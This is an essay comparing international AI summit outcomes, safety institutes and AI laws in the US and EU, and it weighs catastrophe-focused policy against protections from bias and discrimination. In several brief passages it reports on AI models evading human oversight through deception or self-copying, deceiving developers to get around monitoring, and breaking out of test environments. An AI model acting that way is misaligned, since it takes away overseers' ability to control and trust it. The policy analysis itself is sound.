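| **Name** | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| **Attendance** | About 150 people | Leaders, then ministers from about 30 countries | More than 1,000 people | 300,000 or 600,000 people (estimates differ) |
| **Who endorsed the main text** | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | About 60 countries, but not Britain or the United States | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
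| **What companies agreed to** | Government testing of their next models | Publishing safety frameworks with limits for severe risks | Joining an environmental coalition | Publishing data on how people use AI, and testing in more languages |
| **Dangers in the main text** | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, bias, threats to privacy and human rights | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, digital divides, environmental footprint | Digital divides, market concentration, energy use | Demand for energy and natural resources, unspecified "security aspects" |

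### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK government's guidance for the Bletchley summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. The organisers focused the summit on two kinds of risk, misuse (for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. Bias and mass automation were also safety problems under the government's definition, so they were left off the main agenda because of the organisers' choice of focus, not because of what "safety" meant.

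The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reports fairly restrained conclusions from the chairs of the three roundtables tied to existential risk. The group on misuse thought that GPT-4 and similar models made attacks slightly easier for people without much skill. The group on unpredictable advances warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model if it turns out to be dangerous. The group on loss of control concluded that existing models posed no existential risk. It found it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, but thought the evidence was too thin to rule this out and suggested that pausing some development might be suitable.

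Participants in the fourth roundtable, on AI's integration into society, used the language of the other three when they described AI's societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and they wanted tests of AI models to include social measures.

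Some of this reached the text that governments signed. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human rights among the issues it calls "critically important". It then describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. The work programme at the end covers only frontier risks, for which the signatories agreed to build shared evidence and develop policies.

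The critics also attended. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 46 academic and civil-society organisations, including the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power. The list also has 40 industry bodies, and UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reports that half of them are based in the United States. On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a much smaller group. That day's main result was an agreement among ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies to test new models for national security, safety and societal risks, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023). China had signed the declaration but was not part of this agreement.

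Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch accepted that governments should consider speculative dangers, but he complained in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that organisations worried about frontier risks already had money and press attention, and that Britain had added to their influence when it could have balanced it. He wanted the new government testing institutes to examine how a system is produced, including how workers are treated and how the environment is affected. This is a better objection than saying that the summit ignored present harms, because the UK government reported in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that participants wanted to tackle such harms with the same urgency as frontier risks. It also announced, with partners, an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

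The Seoul summit treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The UK government's programme for the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) gave ministers one session on safety and another on sustainability and resilience, which covered labour markets, energy, misinformation and bias. Social-impact priorities seemed to have gained equal standing with safety without displacing it.

They were less equal in what governments promised. The three texts from Seoul, which the Australian government republished with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describe severe risks in some detail, including models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves without permission. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe and aimed to have proposals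 ready before the Paris summit. According to the UK government, sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish frameworks defining intolerable risks and explaining how they would avoid them.

The section on inclusivity has no comparable deadline. Ministers recognised that countries should share AI's benefits equitably, including with vulnerable groups, and committed to promoting AI education. The Bletchley Declaration includes the words "bias" and "fairness", but neither word appears in any of the three Seoul texts, even though bias was on the ministers' programme. The words therefore began to disappear while safety was still the summits' main topic.

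### Paris

France renamed the summit the AI Action Summit and treated earlier meetings as having overemphasized risk. Banners in the Grand Palais promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The official programme did not follow up on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to publish in time for Paris. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes participants hastily arranging hotel rooms around the city to present those frameworks and discuss new security threats.

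That was a loss for safety. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so companies' main reason to keep them was the prospect of having to explain themselves to governments at the next meeting. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* blames the hosts for ignoring what Seoul had started, and quotes the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissing existential risk as "science fiction".

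There was a case for France's shift away from safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American policy institute CSIS, explains that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and encourage people to adopt AI. An analysis published on eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called the summit a success because it rebalanced a debate that the Bletchley summit had tilted towards extreme risk. Macron still supported regulation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward". The American vice-president, JD Vance, by contrast, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety.

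The Paris summit is also the best evidence that social-impact priorities can gain when summits focus less on safety. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, from a policy institute in Cape Town, compares all four summits. It credits the Paris statement with recognising digital divides, the need for AI to have good effects on work, and the aim of encouraging innovation without concentrating markets. Backers also put $400 million into Current AI, an initiative for AI in the public interest. A new coalition on AI's environmental effects had 91 partners, including 11 governments and 37 technology companies. The programme for Africa announced at Bletchley had been much smaller.

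But Macron also announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, more than 200 times what went to Current AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion investment fund. The private money for data centres changed what the summit was about, though it didn't come at the expense of public-interest projects, because it wouldn't otherwise have gone to them. In AI Now's *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) recall that the public-interest theme had seemed promising, but that the lasting news was Macron's praise for France's champions in the AI race. Many civil-society groups had argued that public-interest AI would fail unless governments also dealt with the market power of the largest companies. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) likewise describes a turn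 towards economic growth and competition between countries.

Britain and the United States didn't sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. A minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. If these were the real reasons, Britain might have signed a statement that covered security more fully. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, found it hard to tell what in the text the government objected to.

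Later that year the G7, a group of large rich democracies, also moved away from safety. Lawfare found that its leaders' statement on AI and prosperity focused mainly on power grids and the risk of being left out of the technological revolution. The statement did not mention deepfake fraud, which is a present harm, or AI-assisted biological threats, which are potentially catastrophic.

### New Delhi

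India had a good reason to change the subject again. The earlier hosts were all rich countries, and a government whose citizens can't afford AI, or can't use it in their own language, may reasonably consider exclusion a more pressing danger than loss of control. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) summarises India's approach as accessibility, affordability and global cooperation. Attendance was huge, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's electronics ministry, presented this as a deliberate attempt to democratise the summit. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*.

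The declaration, posted by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), focuses on sharing AI's benefits. It covers affordable computing resources, training for workers and officials, scientific cooperation, and AI systems that use less energy. These social-impact priorities take up more of this declaration than of any earlier summit text.

On social impact, the declaration includes almost nothing about protecting people from harm. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety", "human rights", "bias", "discrimination" or "privacy", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Critics accused the Bletchley summit of neglecting present harms, but the Bletchley Declaration names far more of them than this one, which came from a summit whose motto was welfare and happiness for all.

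A farmer might gain a great deal from an AI system that works in her language, but the declaration does not help someone whom an automated welfare system has wrongly cut off, because it contains nothing about limits, appeals or compensation. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that algorithmic decisions have already locked people out of welfare and other services with little accountability. A month before the summit, they warned that "democratization" could come to mean only that everyone gets access to a chatbot, while a few companies keep control of the computing power and the models.

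*AI Impact Summit* (2026), by Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation that attended, makes a similar criticism. It objects that praise for energy-efficient AI replaced any discussion of how data centres affect the people and environments around them. It also describes an exhibition in which military and surveillance systems stood next to educational chatbots. The organisation still gives the declaration some credit for respecting national sovereignty and referring to multilateral processes. The second point is generous, because the declaration mentions only "existing international and other initiatives" and never names the United Nations. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Marília Maciel's criticism that the summit largely sidelined the UN's work on AI.

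Leading AI companies did make two voluntary commitments at Delhi (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). They would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, to help researchers study effects on jobs and productivity, and strengthen tests of their models in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both commitments are useful, and both concern social impact more than catastrophe. But they commit companies to providing information and better products, whereas the Seoul commitments committed them to defining a level of risk they would not accept. No company at Delhi agreed, for example, to limit the use of its models for monitoring workers.

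People worried about catastrophe were unhappy too. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these reached the official outcome. His list spans the supposed divide between present and future harms.

### Who filled the space?

Investment and national ambition took up most of the Delhi summit, which Brookings calls "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, and two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion and $100 billion over longer periods. The American delegation offered other countries a way to build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models. India joined Pax Silica,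 an American-led alliance to secure supplies of semiconductors.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that civil-society organisations were missing from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the large technology companies attended. The only all-women panel, which included Alondra Nelson, took place in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo argue that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central to the summits and that organisers have now pushed them aside completely.

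They call this corporate capture, but the companies' access doesn't show that they decided what the declaration would leave out. Their access was clearly better, and Deshmukh and colleagues report that every summit has set aside its second day for closed talks between governments and industry. But the Indian government wanted investment and influence, and the American government openly opposed global governance of AI. Either government's position could have led to much the same text without corporate influence.

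The wish for many signatures may explain some of it. The declaration had 88 endorsers when it was released and 92 on the ministry's later list, including China and the United States. Brookings thinks the American signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It may also show how little the text requires. Britain's signature is stranger, because a year earlier it had turned down the Paris statement partly for saying too little about national security. The declaration it endorsed calls for a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" but doesn't explain what they are.

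Research ICT Africa calls the Delhi commitments "operationally thin" and notes that, unlike Paris, the summit produced no new coalition of governments. It wants a safety agenda for harms that are already common in Africa, such as targeted hate and damage to elections. This demand to widen safety is harder to meet when the programme no longer uses the word at all.

So social-impact priorities gained a little in Paris, and in Delhi only where they were compatible with selling more AI. This counts against the idea that concern about catastrophe was the main obstacle to them. It doesn't prove that such concern had been protecting them, since a change of government in Washington and a race for investment could have weakened both agendas. But Deshmukh and colleagues offer one reason to think the two agendas helped each other. They write that the Bletchley summit's emphasis on existential risk "ended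 up spurring heated debate" about the need to refocus on existing harms.

By the time of the Delhi summit, people from the ethics and safety communities were meeting outside the official programme. Alanoca and Okolo list a symposium on participatory AI and a gathering called AI Safety Connect among the events that now serve the two communities. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. They hope it will be better, and ask the organisers to involve civil society in designing the agenda and to help people who can't afford to stay in the city. Geneva already hosts the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Almost half of that summit's speakers in 2025 came from technology companies.

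### What the institutes kept

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. The British institute was to examine everything from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In early 2024 it was testing language models for bias as well as for misuse and the ability to act autonomously.

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change. That was probably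 true for most of its researchers, but it can't have been true for anyone studying bias.

The institute's work remains broader than the word "security" suggests. It has kept its research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that may not be aligned, both of which are relevant even when no hostile person is involved. It also still studies how AI influences people, including through political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. People whom a biased model might treat unfairly lost the most from the renaming. Marsh had hoped the institute would take up citizens' participation, working conditions and environmental effects, and the renaming made that much less likely.

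In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, and resist foreign rules that it considered burdensome to American companies. According to Brookings, CAISI still convenes an international network of safety institutes, and a newer initiative works on standards for AI agents.

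In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House went further and told CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. But some parts of the government kept civil rights in their AI policy. Brookings points to guidance from April 2025 that directs federal agencies to maintain "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy" when they use AI themselves.

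In both countries, research on extreme risks survived much better than research on discrimination after the institutes dropped the word "safety". National security is a simpler explanation for this than a critic's suspicion that the institutes had always put catastrophic risks first. Defence and intelligence officials want to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power station, and they have little professional interest in whether it ranks job applicants fairly. Their priorities also explain why loss of control, the risk that alignment researchers care about most, was not among the dangers Lutnick singled out for CAISI. It doesn't fit as neatly into a list of weapons and foreign adversaries.

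### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also supported a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. RUSI says discussion of the report at that summit ended up in a back room. Bengio presented the second edition in New Delhi.

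The report's treatment of social harms changed between the two editions. The table shows which subjects had a section of their own.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to individuals from fake content | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people's opinions | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
| Damage to the environment | Yes | No |
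| Market concentration | Yes | No |
| Unequal capacity for AI research between countries | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy, including dependence on AI | No | Yes |

The 2026 edition covers only emerging risks, defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Brookings describes it as unusually concrete about how to test models and reduce the dangers, and candid about the gaps in the evidence. Covering fewer subjects makes that easier. It is also reasonable to have scarce experts work on problems that nobody else has summarised, and there is already a large literature on biased algorithms. The edition still covers some social harms, with a section on jobs retained from before and a new one on autonomy.

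Still, Bengio and his colleagues chose this scope, and hostile politicians may have had nothing to do with it. The choice resembles Britain's reasoning in 2023 that a safety project can leave bias and inequality to others. That reasoning was easier to defend when the Bletchley Declaration named those problems and the British institute planned to study them. By February 2026, the institute had stopped focusing on bias, the new edition of the safety report had no section on bias, and the Delhi declaration didn't mention it. The UN has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose representatives spoke at several sessions in New Delhi. The panel may take up some of the subjects that the safety report put aside.

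## Which harms do AI laws cover?

Unlike the summit declarations, statutes are legally binding, but most AI statutes serve only one of the two sets of aims. Fisher Phillips, an American law firm, contrasts New York's RAISE Act, which addresses catastrophic harm, with most state AI laws and bills, which address bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

Two imaginary cases help compare the laws. In the first, an employer gives job applicants a timed online test, and its hiring system rejects people whose disabilities make them slow with a mouse. In the second, a frontier model gives someone expert help in making a pathogen, and the pathogen's release kills 200 people. Whether a law applies to either case depends mostly on how it defines its terms.

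### Catastrophes: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

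- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

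SB 53 applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

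SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An incident can qualify even if it hurt no one. For example, a developer must report that a model deceived it to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who reveal such dangers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage them.

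These are mostly duties to disclose. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, and SB 53 doesn't specify a level of danger at which a company must keep a model off the market. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to file a report. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

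New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same kind of framework. It is stricter in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million after the first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law and can add further reporting rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

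Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that RAISE would originally have covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version uses California's $500 million revenue threshold for most of its duties, so a developer with a very expensive model but revenue below that could be exempt from them.

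Both definitions exclude discrimination, job loss, invasion of privacy and political manipulation. They also exclude some mass deaths. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths wouldn't count because they didn't result from a single incident. If a model helped a terrorist design a conventional bomb, the case would probably meet none of the three conditions, because the weapon isn't on the list and a person is in charge throughout. The same is probably true of a cyberattack that a human criminal directs closely.

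One part of SB 53 concerns who benefits from AI. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power and support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". Labour organisations get three of the consortium's 14 seats. This part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Decisions about individuals: Colorado and California

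Colorado's AI Act of May 2024, SB 24-205, was the leading American attempt to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about employment, housing, healthcare, insurance, education and finance. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), businesses that used such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell consumers about its use. An employer would therefore have had to look for bias before anyone complained.

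Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026 while they tried to agree on a revision. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department intervened. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he wouldn't enforce the old law that summer while a replacement was pending. The legislature passed the replacement on 12 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it two days later.

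The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. An employer that uses automated technology to influence hiring must give applicants notice. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the result, and consider the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. However, the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

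The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new law makes clear that both the employer and the software's developer can be liable, each according to its share of the fault. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Enforcement of the notice and review rules is much weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

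PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports a more favourable reading by the law firm Mintz. Mintz correctly notes that the new law covers a wider range of software than "high-risk" AI, and that it can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the software's output meaningfully shapes the result. This breadth doesn't make up for what the rewrite removed, because the new law doesn't require any employer to check whether its software discriminates, even though more employers will have to tell applicants about it.

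California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy law, and they also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, while Colorado's also cover small employers and nonprofits. California's rules also apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

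Where California's rules do apply, they give people more protection. A business must explain beforehand how the system works, and must let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But it needn't offer either option for hiring software that only assesses how well applicants could do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

### Both kinds of harm: the EU AI Act

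The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses both sets of aims through two separate groups of rules. One group depends on how people use a system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, and parts of policing and education. A company that sells a hiring system must assess the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The system must also meet EU accessibility requirements for disabled people. Someone harmed by a decision has a right to an explanation of the system's role. Public bodies and some private ones must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but most private employers are exempt.

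The other group of rules depends on the model. The EU hurriedly changed its draft to deal with generative models after ChatGPT appeared, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final Act singles out general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

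The EU AI Act defines systemic risk far more broadly than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. Its definition covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. On paper, large-scale discrimination by a general-purpose model could qualify.

In practice, much depends on the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

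- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

When a company looks for other systemic risks, it must consider several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, but the company itself decides whether its model poses a systemic risk to those rights.

An early draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. A later draft moved it, along with other threats to rights, to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil-society groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that this made protecting people's rights optional. The final version requires companies to consider rights more than that draft did, but it still doesn't treat threats to rights like the four named risks.

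The difference is reasonable in one respect: whether a language model discriminates against disabled applicants depends a lot on what an employer builds with it, and the high-risk rules already cover hiring systems. The two sets of rules were meant to fill each other's gaps. But the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the Act's main protection against weapons and loss of control will apply for more than two years before its main protection against discrimination does.

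### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but three serious proposals were before Congress by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Most distinctive measure |
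|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

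Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally or releases it. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require human oversight of AI research, so the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The drawback is that most measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

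Hashim and colleagues describe no measures concerning hiring, lending or public benefits. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs names public safety, critical infrastructure and national security as under threat, and complains that companies' models "break out of test environments", as AI agents had done during the preceding summer.

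None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls hers a floor for the states, not a ceiling. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have overridden new state laws on auditing frontier models, reporting incidents and disclosing risks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, says it would generally have preserved the states' authority over how people deploy and use AI. So that version threatened future laws like SB 53 more than laws like Colorado's.

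The definition of catastrophe could change too. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from FRONTIER's sponsors, did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. This would make it easier to count harm that builds up over separate events. But the draft also left out models deceiving their developers, which the state laws treat as a reportable incident.

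### The rejected applicant and the attack

| Law | Hiring system that rejects disabled applicants | Model that helps someone make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered: risk framework and incident report |
| New York RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered: risk framework and faster incident report |
| Colorado's 2024 law (never in force) | Covered: duty to prevent discrimination | Not covered |
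| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered: notice, explanation and human review | Not covered |
| California's automated-decision rules | Covered if nobody properly reviews the output | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Covered as a high-risk use from December 2027 | Covered as a systemic risk |

Only the EU Act covers both cases, though a developer and an employer would have to follow different rules on different timetables. The American laws hardly overlap. SB 53 wouldn't cover the hiring system however many applicants it unfairly rejected, because losing a job offer doesn't count as an injury or property damage under that law. Colorado's law doesn't cover the pathogen case, because nobody made a decision about a consumer. The three federal proposals would strengthen protection only against the attack.

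"Covered" also means different things in the two columns. Suppose that the rejected applicant lives in Colorado. Under the new law, SB 26-189, she would at least learn that software helped to reject her, which applicants usually can't find out. Her right to correct her data wouldn't help much, because the test accurately recorded that she took longer than other people. It is unfair to use her speed with a mouse to predict how well she would do the job, but the law doesn't require the employer to correct scores or predictions. She could ask a person to reconsider, unless the employer showed that this was commercially unreasonable.

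Her strongest claim comes from laws that don't mention AI. The federal Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits most employers from using tests that screen out disabled people unless the test relates to the job and the business needs it. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, such as extra time. California's civil rights regulator applied the same idea to software in rules that took effect in October 2025, warning that a system measuring reaction time may discriminate against disabled applicants. New York City has a law specifically for hiring software, but the annual bias audits it requires cover sex, race and ethnicity, not disability.

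Anti-discrimination law mostly helps after the harm, when someone sues. The catastrophe laws are meant to work beforehand, because a fine can't help 200 people who have already died, but they don't guarantee prevention. A developer that had described the danger honestly, followed its own framework and reported the attack on time would have complied with SB 53, even though its model helped to kill people. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, so the victims' families would have to use ordinary law, such as negligence, which both states leave available.

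The federal SAFE AI Act might not help the families much more. Liability for a model's *unintended actions* fits cases where an agent breaks into a company's computers without being told to. It fits less well when a model answers an attacker's questions and the attacker carries out the attack, though the final wording could include or exclude such cases.

### Did laws on catastrophe displace laws on discrimination?

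The timing supports the critics. California and New York enacted laws on catastrophic AI risks in late 2025, and Colorado cut back its law on AI discrimination in May 2026. Congress is now considering three bills on frontier models. But if concern about catastrophe caused the cuts in Colorado, we would expect that concern to have motivated the people who wanted them, or legislators to have traded one kind of law for the other.

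The opposition in Colorado came mainly from business. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that business groups criticised the 2024 law's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, the parts the legislature removed. Polis, a Democrat, had reservations from the start. PYMNTS also mentions constitutional challenges and recommendations from a state AI policy working group. The Trump administration also pressured the state through the Justice Department's intervention and an executive order against state AI laws. By the end, the replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and one of its main sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the original.

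These opponents wanted fewer duties. They weren't asking Colorado to focus on superintelligence instead, and the replacement law contains nothing about catastrophic risk. Someone who thought extinction mattered much more than biased hiring would have had little reason to spend money repealing a law about biased hiring.

Laws on catastrophe also lost their strictest duties. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe and held them liable if they didn't. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills on frontier models emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to that controversy. Fisher Phillips calls the final RAISE Act narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed in June 2025. CSIS notes that the federal government opposed state laws on frontier AI too. So bills from both agendas began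 with a duty of care and ended mostly with a duty to disclose, after many of the same opponents resisted them. This looks much more like general resistance to regulating AI than like one agenda defeating the other.

California is the best single test of whether laws on catastrophe take time or political support away from other protections, because it was the first state to pass one. The state still acted on other harms. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted that year. Two weeks after SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, which SB 53 doesn't let victims of a catastrophe do. The civil rights rules on hiring software took effect that October, and the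 regulator completed its rules on automated decisions during the same period.

Critics could fairly cite another bill Newsom vetoed that month. SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Unions backed it and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Newsom said it imposed broad notice requirements even on businesses that used harmless tools. The veto fits O'Sullivan's complaint that governments regulate future catastrophe and neglect the automated management of workers, but the reason Newsom gave differs from O'Sullivan's explanation.

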